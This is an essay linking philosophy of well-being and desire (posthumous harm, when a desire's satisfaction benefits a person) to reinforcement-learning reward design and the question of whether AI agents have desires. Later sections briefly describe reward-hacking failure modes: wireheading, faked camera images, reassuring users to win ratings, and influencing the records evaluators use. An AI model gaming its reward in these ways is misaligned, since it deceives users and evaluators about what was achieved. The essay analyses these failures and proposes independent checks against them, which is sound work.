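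Heathwood examines this question in detail, on the assumption that people stop existing entirely when they die. His main example is Zed, who wants to be cremated but whose family buries him instead. The most important argument that this harms Zed has two premises:

1. An event can be bad for someone even if it has no effect on their experience.
2. If so, an event after a person's death can be bad for that person.

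The deceived man and the experience machine support the first premise. The usual objection to the second, which goes back to Epicurus, is that Zed can't be harmed by his burial because he no longer exists when it happens. This objection relies on what Heathwood calls the *existence requirement*, the principle that an event can be bad in itself for someone at a time only if they exist at that time. The cause of a harm can still come before the person exists. A company that dumps toxic waste two years before Jules is born may harm Jules, but the harm happens once Jules exists.

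In 1984, George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg both argued that events after a person's death can harm the person who was once alive. They reasoned that the person had the desire while alive, so its frustration was bad for them then. Feinberg had previously suggested that a dead person's interests were the real victims, but he abandoned this view because it treated each interest as if it were a little person.

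Critics object that Pitcher and Feinberg's answer requires the burial to cause something in the past. Combined with the existence requirement, this objection implies that the burial can't harm Zed after his death, because he no longer exists, or before it, because causes don't work backwards.

Heathwood thinks defenders can escape the second half of the dilemma. Suppose Mia says today's cigarette is her last, but she smokes another in five years. The later cigarette makes it true that today's was not her last, but it doesn't change today's cigarette. In the same way, the burial makes it true that Zed's earlier desire was a frustrated one. If having a frustrated desire is bad for a person at the time they have it, it was bad for Zed while he was alive. This doesn't require changing the past, because it was true all along that his desire would be frustrated, even though nobody knew.

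This answers the charge of backward causation well, but it commits its defenders to the view that people benefit or suffer when they have the desire. Heathwood thinks that view has serious problems.

Some philosophers have looked for something that survives death and can be harmed. Daniel Sperling proposed a non-material "Human Subject", and Christopher Frugé proposed that people continue as abstract objects. Heathwood asks how either could be the same individual as the person who died, or could have well-being without being conscious. Frugé now rejects the existence requirement and accepts that a person can be harmed after death even though no subject exists.

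Another argument draws on how we treat the dead. It seems wrong to bury Zed against his wishes, and a natural explanation is that it would harm him. But Heathwood points out that it could be wrong for other reasons. His family might be breaking a promise or violating his rights, and either could be wrong without making his life worse.

Heathwood finds it hard to know whether posthumous harm is real, and he finds this unsettling because so much depends on the answer in practice. He also doubts that we can first find the true theory of well-being and then apply it to the dead. Mark Overvold, for example, found posthumous benefit so implausible that he revised his desire theory to exclude it. The revised theory counts only desires for events that require the person to exist when they happen.

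### When does Alice benefit?

Suppose that in 2026 Alice wants a child to escape malaria and donates money for a bed net. She dies in 2027, and in 2028 the net saves the child. Assume that her desire is the kind whose satisfaction can benefit her. If she does benefit, we can ask when the benefit occurs.

The answer also has to cover desires that people give up. Choo imagines Gary, who at 21 wants to live in Japan. He loses interest by his late twenties, but when he is 30 his company sends him there anyway, and he doesn't mind going. On most of the views below, Alice and Gary are similar because neither still has the desire when what they wanted happens.

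| View | Defenders | When does Alice benefit? | When does Gary benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of desire | Dorsey, Donald Bruckner | 2026 | At 21 |
| Time of object | Harriet Baber | 2028 | At 30 |
| Whichever is later | Eden Lin | 2028, or never if she must exist | At 30 |
| Both times together | Duncan Purves | 2026 and 2028 as one combined time | At 21 and 30 as one combined time |
| Only when both coincide | Heathwood in 2005, Forrester | Never | Never |
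| Time of desire, but only if the object comes first or at the same time | Choo | Never | Never |
| At no particular time | Harry Silverstein, Ben Bramble | She benefits, but not at a time | He benefits, but not at a time |

Dorsey uses the *resonance constraint*, the idea that what is good for people must in some way engage them, to argue that the benefit occurs at the time of the desire. If benefits happen at particular times, Dorsey argues, they should happen when the person cares about the thing, which for Alice was in 2026. The blog post *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires* (2013) doubts that benefits need a time at all, but also prefers the time of desire if they do.

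The drawback is that Alice benefits two years before anyone saves the child. Bruckner compares this with a shooting that counts as a killing only once the victim dies, so the later event determines what the earlier one was. Choo replies that similar reasoning would let people benefit before they have the desire. If it was true in 1999 that Alice would one day want the child saved and that the child would be saved, her desire would already have been satisfied in 1999. Dorsey could answer that a desire Alice hasn't formed can't engage her, but it still seems odd to say that in 2026 she had what she wanted.

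Dorsey must also accept that satisfying a desire can benefit a person who has given it up. In Dorsey's own example, a person in January 2010 wants to climb Mount Everest in 2012, later loses the desire and dreads the climb, but has to do it anyway. On the time-of-desire view, the climb was good for the person in January 2010, when they still wanted it.

Baber's time-of-object view fits the ordinary thought that people get what they want when it happens. But it implies that Alice benefits in 2028, when she no longer exists, and Baber accepts this. It also implies that the forced climb is good for the climber in 2012, while they dread it. When a desire is about the past, the benefit or harm can come before the desire. Heathwood gives the example of Fabienne, a new baseball fan who wants the Dodgers to have won the 2018 World Series. They lost, so on this view the loss was bad for her in 2018,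 before she cared about baseball.

Lin avoids that result by choosing whichever time is later, so Fabienne's loss occurs when she becomes a fan. Under the simple version, Alice still benefits after her death, so Lin also offers one with the existence requirement, under which she doesn't. Under both versions, Gary benefits at 30 from something he no longer wants.

Purves treats the two times as parts of one time, much as a class can meet on Mondays and Fridays. The drawback is that Alice benefits over the combined time but at no moment within it. She also doesn't exist for all of it, which conflicts with the existence requirement.

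*Concurrentism* is the view that people benefit only while they both want something and have it. It gives the natural answer about Gary and rules out benefits after death, which Forrester considers an advantage. Forrester's argument starts from a simple rule for the size of a benefit:

$$B(t) = S(t)$$

Here B(t) is how much a satisfied desire benefits a person at time t, and S(t) is how strongly they want the thing at that time. In 2028 the strength of Alice's desire is zero, so she can't benefit then.

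Forrester argues against the time-of-desire view by describing a person who always gets things at the wrong time. Suppose someone wants rain throughout a dry week and sunshine throughout the wet week that follows. The rain comes a week after they start wanting it, and the sunshine came the week before they wanted it. On the time-of-desire view, the person seems to benefit the whole time, although they never have the weather they want when they want it. The argument assumes that the person wants rain without wanting it on a particular date. If they want rain on Monday, a shower the following week doesn't satisfy the desire. Forrester acknowledges that the argument fails if desires always include dates.

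A drawback of concurrentism is that it excludes many desires. We often want things for a future in which we may no longer want them, and we sometimes want things to have been true of the past. Dorsey also finds it arbitrary to treat distance in time differently from distance in space, since most concurrentists accept that an event can benefit someone far away who never learns of it. Forrester's version partly avoids Dorsey's objection because it also rules out benefits from events the person never learns of.

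Choo tries to keep concurrentism's answer about Gary without giving up desires about the past. At fifty, Helen takes up singing again and wants to have sung well when she was young. She did, and Choo thinks this is good for her now, even if she never finds out. On Choo's view, a person can benefit at a time only if they have the desire then and everything necessary for the benefit has happened. Helen meets both conditions at fifty. Alice never meets both at once, because in 2026 nobody has saved the child and in 2028 she has no desires.

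The drawback is that Choo treats past and future differently, so it can be good for Helen to have sung well long ago but not good for Alice that the child is saved after her death. Choo argues that the two principles explain the difference, but admits that not everyone shares these judgments about Helen and Gary. Choo also needs another reason to respect the wishes of the dead, and leaves that for later work.

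Finally, Alice might benefit without benefiting at any particular time. This avoids the problem of the missing subject, but it is implausible as a rule for all benefits and harms, because a headache is clearly bad for people while they have it. Heathwood objects that if only posthumous benefits and harms are timeless, the exception looks made up to solve the problem.

Most people would find it easier to believe that Alice benefits than that Gary does, so defenders of posthumous benefit have tried to distinguish the two cases. One way is to look at what each person wanted. Parfit points out that someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if they still feel like it then. If Gary's desire was conditional in this way, living in Japan doesn't satisfy it. Alice's desire can't depend on her still having it if she expects to be dead when it is fulfilled.

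But some desires that people later lose were never conditional on their continuing to have them. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped caring about it. Most people find it hard to believe that this gives him a strong reason to write poems in middle age. Richard Brandt similarly describes a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Even if the boy insists that he wants the ride whether or not he still likes the idea at fifty, skipping it seems harmless.

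Another response is that missing the ride did harm the boy, but we can ignore that harm because it is in the past. Most people would rather have had ten hours of pain yesterday than have one hour later today, so past harms seem to matter less to our choices. Heathwood warns that this response may apply too widely. If we can ignore past harms, we can also ignore the harm to Zed and any benefit that Alice received in 2026.

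A last attempt to distinguish the two cases appeals to why each desire ended. Gary changed his mind, but Alice died still wanting the child to be safe. This is probably closest to the ordinary view, but Heathwood thinks it is incomplete. If a blow to the head had ended Gary's desire for the roller coaster, he would not have changed his mind, but we could still ignore the desire on his fiftieth birthday. Anyone who says Alice benefits has to explain why losing a desire by dying is different from losing it through a head injury.

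## What do theories of desire imply for the design of rewards?

A person's desire and a robot's reward both seem to specify something to aim for. Whether conclusions about one apply to the other depends partly on what, if anything, a reward signal corresponds to in a human mind. De Font-Reaulx (2026) compares three answers in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk to philosophers and reinforcement learning researchers.

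The question is hard because standard reinforcement learning uses reward both as the signal that updates the agent's value estimates and as the quantity the agent tries to maximize. In people, the learning signal seems to need to be simple and inborn, like the brain's response to sugar, but few people would call that response their goal in life.

### Innate signals, goals or evidence

According to *nativism*, reward is a signal that certain stimuli trigger from birth, such as high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. Everything else gets its value by predicting these stimuli, as a $20 bill does. Nativism fits TD learning well, but it implies that science and love are valuable only as means to stimulation, and that the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggers the signal. De Font-Reaulx points out that people regard similar behaviour, such as compulsively scrolling through bad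 news, as a problem and can resist it on reflection.

The *goal-based view* holds that reward is the achievement of things a person has come to want for their own sake, such as their children's happiness. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, develop a version of this view. They start from the fact that nature doesn't hand out points. A game-playing program receives its score directly, but an animal gets only tastes, sights and other sensations, and has to work out their value for itself. They propose that the brain stores desired levels, or *setpoints*, for quantities such as food and water. If x is the animal's present condition, x′ its condition after an action and x* the setpoint, the reward is the distance the action removes:

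$$r = \lVert x^* - x \rVert - \lVert x^* - x' \rVert$$

An animal that is one unit short of food and three units short of water is √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16 from its setpoint. A unit of water reduces this distance to 2.24, for a reward of 0.93, while a unit of food reduces it only to 3, for a reward of 0.16. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn setpoints for things like financial stability and moral worth.

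De Font-Reaulx objects that learning a new goal already requires a measure of success, which goals are supposed to provide. He also doubts that the wish to prove a mathematical conjecture could play the same role in the mind as a taste for calories.

His own view, *evidentialism*, separates the two roles. The signals are innate and simple, but the mind tries to maximize a hidden quantity, which he calls *basic value*. It treats the signals as evidence of that value, much as light reaching the eye is evidence of an object's distance. Someone who wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories has revised an estimate of value by reasoning, without receiving a new reward signal.

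This does not commit him to the view that value exists outside the mind. He imagines Kurt, who tries to be as holy as possible. We can explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of holiness, even if nothing in the world is holy.

An online post similarly argues that reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values. One commenter raised the case of a sadist who feels good when hurting people but avoids doing it. On this view, the pleasure could be misleading evidence about what the sadist values. But the sadist might instead value hurting people and value other things more, and the example doesn't show which description is right.

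### Learning about a hidden parameter

De Font-Reaulx makes the view precise by adding a hidden parameter θ to the usual model of reinforcement learning. This parameter determines the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of each step. The agent never observes θ, but after each step it receives an observation o whose probability depends on θ. It can then update its belief b by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta)\; b_t(\theta)$$

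For example, suppose an agent thinks doughnuts are equally likely to have a basic value of 1 (good) or −1 (bad). They have a 90% chance of tasting pleasant if they are good and a 60% chance if they are bad. After one pleasant bite, the probability that they are good rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, and their estimated value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the agent then reads a label that is four times as likely if doughnuts are bad, the probability falls to 27% and the estimated value to about −0.45.

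By the same calculation, such an agent would have no reason to wirehead. If a button produces a pleasant taste whatever doughnuts are like, that taste is equally likely under both hypotheses, so pressing the button doesn't change the agent's beliefs.

The agent doesn't need Bayes' rule to learn, however. Ordinary TD learning still converges to the correct values in small problems, where the agent can store a separate estimate for every state, if the signal is correct on average:

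$$\mathbb{E}[\,o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}\,] = u_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here θ* is the true parameter. A meal with a basic value of 1 could produce a signal of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, and the errors would cancel out. Kosoy's unbiased experiments meet a similar condition. De Font-Reaulx's example of failure is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. If a doughnut has a basic value of −1 and always produces a signal of 2, TD learning settles on 2, and eating more doughnuts never corrects the error.

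The simple learner also loses the protection against wireheading. It cannot represent where a signal came from, so it raises its estimate after every positive signal, including one from a button. Only an agent with a good model of its own signals can discount fake ones, as with the belief-based rewards that Hibbard and Everitt proposed.

The AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has questioned the distinction behind evidentialism. In an online discussion, paul_dfr, apparently de Font-Reaulx, contrasted a "constitutive" reading, on which the reward signal is the thing the agent optimizes, with an "evidential" one. Byrnes replied that a reward function is whatever function fills a certain slot in the algorithm, and that how the trained agent relates to it is a computer science question whose answer depends on the algorithm. He asked for examples of algorithms of each kind.

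In the reply Byrnes received, the example of the constitutive kind was standard TD learning, and the example of the evidential kind was an agent that maximizes a hidden quantity it observes with random noise. Byrnes has a point about simple learners, because a TD program runs the same way whether we call its input the goal or noisy evidence of the goal. The distinction matters in practice only when the agent has another source of information, such as the label on the doughnut, and uses it to change its estimate.

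It could also affect how cautious an agent is. The same commenter suggested that an agent unsure whether its signals are accurate would hesitate to do anything irreversible. Suppose a permanent change has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting now is worth 2 on average. If waiting loses 1 but reveals the truth, the agent can wait and make the change only if it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average. If nothing would ever reveal the truth, the agent would only lose 1 by waiting.

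Evidentialism also relies on the disputed claim that the brain carries explicit estimates of value. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, describe a long debate over whether it does, at least for the values of actions. Some critics prefer policy-gradient models, which can choose actions without such estimates, but Fox and Loewenstein argue that these models aren't free of value either. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that even if the brain represents value and reward, identifying our values with those representations leaves something out.

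### Can a means become an end?

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews evidence that animals can develop new goals by coming to value things that were originally neutral. In a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them sugar water with a chemical that made them sick, so they no longer wanted it. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself.

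The effect can be stronger for cues further from the original reward. In a study by Rescorla, animals learned that a light predicted food and then that a tone predicted the light. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. However, this study measured automatic responses, and researchers have not tested whether animals would work to hear the tone.

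Rigoli's explanation is that the brain can't plan every action all the way to food or safety, so it saves effort by treating reliable steps along the way as ends. People may also adopt ends they see others pursuing. In a classic experiment, children who had watched an adult attack a doll later attacked it themselves, although nobody had rewarded the adult. The evidence for this second process is weaker, because the children may have copied the behaviour without acquiring a new goal. In another study, reading about someone who wanted money made people pursue money more, but only if they already valued it.

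These findings weaken the objection that the goal-based view can't explain new goals, since learning can start from innate rewards and produce ends that outlast them. But they don't rule out the other two views. A nativist can say that the rats had stored a high value for the cue and had no experience that would lower it. An evidentialist can say the same about the rats' estimate of basic value. Rigoli thinks it is too strict to exclude stored values from the reward function, so the disagreement is partly about what to call a reward.

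The rats' behaviour matters more to a designer than the label, because an agent that learns to pursue a surrogate may keep pursuing it after it stops leading to anything the designer wants. A cue that repeatedly appears without any innate reward gradually loses its effect on the rats, but an agent whose training has ended may never be corrected in this way.

### Desires as part of a learning system

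Some philosophers use reward to explain what a desire is. Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) distinguishes three accounts, in which desires are essentially what moves us to act, what disposes us to pleasure, or what makes us open to reward-based learning. Schroeder defends the third. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) formulates it, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning.

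Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder later gave the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. When he takes a correct step, his partner smiles and his brain releases a learning signal that makes him more likely to repeat the step. The smile, or the approval it expresses, is therefore something he wants.

The theory has the advantage of excluding mere habits. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to turn on radios, yet he doesn't seem to want them on. The main objection is that, under the theory, a creature that could neither act nor feel could still want sunny days, as long as it could represent them and learn in the right way.

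Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires belong to the brain's reward system, which compares the reward it expected with the reward it received. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with what produces received reward, but Pober identifies them with what the system expects to be rewarding. The two theories disagree about the case of Homer, who remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, he never wanted that bar, only a taste he wrongly believed it had. Pober finds it more natural to say that he wanted the bar and it disappointed him. Pober also argues that a desire has to come before the action it causes, whereas received reward comes afterwards.

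On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, received reward also can't be inaccurate, because whatever the system registers is the reward at that moment. An evidentialist would say the same signal can be misleading.

Alice's brain might produce a learning signal if she heard that the child was well. On Schroeder's theory, that would help explain why she counts as wanting the child to be well. But her desire is for the child's health, not for the signal, so it can be satisfied even if her brain never produces the signal.

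### Comparing theories of desire with reward designs

Several views about what benefits a person resemble ways of computing a reward. The comparison below is an inference from both literatures, and neither has established it.

| View about people | Similar reward design | What both leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Experience requirement | Observation-based reward | Anything that makes no difference to what the person experiences or the agent observes |
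| Simplest desire theory | State-based reward | Nothing, merely because it is unseen |
| Forrester's awareness requirement | Reward only if the outcome is real and the agent detects it | Unseen successes and convincing fakes |
| Concurrentism, the view that the desire and its object must coincide | Reward that stops with the episode | Anything that happens after the desire or the episode has ended |

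The resemblance is useful for finding counterexamples. A forged letter that convinces Alice the child is well corresponds to a photograph of a clean floor taped over a robot's camera. A child who recovers without Alice's knowledge corresponds to a floor the robot cleans while its camera is broken. Anyone who proposes a reward can check it against both cases. Forrester's requirement shows that a design can exclude the faked success but, in doing so, ignore the unseen success.

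But the arguments for each view don't transfer easily to reward design. The experience requirement is about what is good for the person who has the experience, while a reward normally serves the purposes of someone other than the agent that receives it. De Brigard's results on the experience machine are some evidence about what people value for themselves, but they give nobody a reason to accept a robot that looks at photographs of clean floors instead of cleaning. Even a hedonist would want a medical robot to relieve patients' pain rather than to see reports that the pain had gone.

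A more basic difference is that a desire can be satisfied without any signal, but training needs one. Suppose two copies of an agent choose charities that try to save children's lives, and both receive the same recorded rewards. The children live in one case and die in the other, but nobody records this. If the training is otherwise the same, it produces identical agents. A designer can define the reward as the children's survival, but the definition doesn't affect training until someone measures the outcome, samples it or finds a surrogate for it.

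Some problems for desire theories are easy to solve in reward design. In Kagan's example, a person wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. A designer could add a single bonus of 1 to each episode if the number is prime, but every policy would get the same bonus, so it would not change which policy is best. The designer can therefore leave the bonus out without deciding whether the person would benefit from the number being prime.

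The end of an episode also differs from the end of a desire because a designer chooses it. The subscription company might score its agent after a week to discourage tampering but still care very much about renewals in month six. Conversely, a concurrentist could, without contradiction, train an agent on outcomes that arrive after its shutdown, because those outcomes may benefit other people.

Finally, even with a theory of what benefits someone, we would still need to find out which rewards teach an agent to produce those benefits. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that we shouldn't think of reward as a measure of how good outcomes are. Potential-based shaping, for example, rewards a maze robot for steps that nobody thinks are valuable in themselves. Even a perfectly accurate reward may not teach the intended goal, as with the cleaning robot that learns to seek bright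 rooms.

### Rewarding an assistant for what its user never sees

Suppose Alice asks an AI assistant to give $1,000 to whichever charity will protect the most children from malaria. One charity would protect 100 children and send her warm letters about them. Another would protect 150 and send nothing. Training will probably favour the charity that writes letters if the assistant's reward is Alice's rating a month later, but it will favour the other if the reward is the number of children protected.

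Philosophers disagree about whether the additional 50 children would benefit Alice if she never heard of them. The designer doesn't have to settle this, because Alice asked for children to be protected, and the children benefit either way. Similarly, if Zed tells an assistant to arrange his cremation, the assistant may have good reason to do so after his death even if nothing can harm the dead. Heathwood points out that a promise could explain why Zed's family should respect his wishes, and the same seems to apply to an assistant's operator.

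The theories conflict when only the user's own good is at stake. Suppose a musician can afford either to get her songs to 10,000 listeners abroad, whom she will never hear about, or to hold a concert for 200 people at home. She wants people to love her music, and she has asked the assistant to do whatever is best for her. Choo's judgment that a musician can benefit from listeners she never hears about favours sending the songs abroad, while Forrester's requirement that she be aware of the benefit favours the concert. A designer who rewards one choice takes a side, so it would be better for the assistant to ask the musician.

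The assistant also has to identify the desire correctly. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin distinguishes several ways people value things, and an assistant might act differently depending on which one it learns from. The assistant could learn from Alice's choices, her considered desires and beliefs, her brain's estimates of value, or her *reward function*, which Butlin defines as her innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as valuable for learning. Her considered desire is for children to be healthy, but her reward function might respond more strongly to a friendly letter than to their health.

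Butlin asks whether human reward functions would nevertheless be a good target for AI systems. A target is good, on this test, if a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. Human reward functions might meet this standard, because people seem to find social contact and progress in learning innately rewarding, so a high-reward life might include real friendships, knowledge and achievement as well as plenty of food. But electrical stimulation could produce a high-reward life if reward is a signal inside the brain, and an experience machine could produce one if reward is pleasure. Humans may also have several reward functions, or none, because the brain appears to use more than one system for learning values. These are serious problems for the proposal, and the first two are also objections to observation-based reward.

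Learning from choices is also difficult because different desires can lead to the same choice. Alice's donation is consistent with wanting to save children and with wanting to feel generous. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumptions that a reward function can represent people's preferences and that those preferences adequately represent their values. If it is right, an assistant could satisfy every preference that Alice's past choices suggest and still miss what she cares about.

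There is a good case for rewarding an assistant when it satisfies a desire that the user will never see satisfied, provided that someone else can check. If the reward depends on Alice's belief, the assistant can earn it by reassuring her. If it depends on an outcome she can't see, the assistant can earn it by influencing the records the evaluator uses, and Alice can't catch the error. An independent survey of some of the children would reduce both problems. If nobody can check, the reward has to come from a forecast, preferably one the assistant can't influence.

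### Does the agent have desires of its own?

An assistant could serve Alice's desires without having any itself. Whether it has desires depends first on what a desire is, and the theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest different answers. How they apply to AI agents is again an inference.

| To desire something is to… | Would a trained agent qualify? |
|---|---|
| Be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about | Yes, if it has beliefs and uses them to pursue the thing in various ways |
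| Be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened | Only if it can feel pleasure |
| Believe that it is good, or have it appear good | Only if it can have such beliefs or appearances |
| Use representations of it to drive reward-based learning | Perhaps, at least during training |
| Have enough of the typical features of desire | Possibly, with no sharp boundary |

The theory based on action is the most widely held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and is probably the easiest for an AI agent to satisfy. The theory based on learning is harder to apply to reinforcement learning than it seems. In many systems an outside program computes the reward, so the agent's own representation of the outcome may play no part in producing the reward. If developers stop training an agent before they release it, the theory might also imply that the agent loses its desires on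 release, even though it behaves just as before.

Having desires would not be enough to show that their satisfaction matters for the agent's sake. The simplest desire theory of well-being, combined with the action-based theory of desire, implies that an agent could be benefited or harmed without being conscious. A hedonist would deny this, because hedonism holds that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make an agent better or worse off. Heathwood's view falls between the two. He counts only desires that involve genuine attraction, so a disposition to pursue something, like that of the man who turns on radios, would not be enough. Galen Strawson argues that desire itself requires consciousness, which would mean that an agent that isn't conscious has no desires to satisfy.

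Philip Thomas assumes that AI systems might someday have experiences such as pain or pleasure, according to the schedule for his talk at UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*. Without settling whether they will, he proposes considering the quality of those experiences alongside the systems' performance.

Even if an agent's desires matter, a high reward is not necessarily good for it. If an agent wants clean floors, a clean floor satisfies its desire and a reward for a photograph of one doesn't. A negative reward isn't necessarily bad for the agent either. Suppose a developer trains a language model with GRPO and changes the rewards for failure and success from 0 and 1 to −1 and 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average from every reward, so each attempt gets the same score as before and the training has the same effect. If the model never sees the rewards,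 the change can't make its training better or worse for it.
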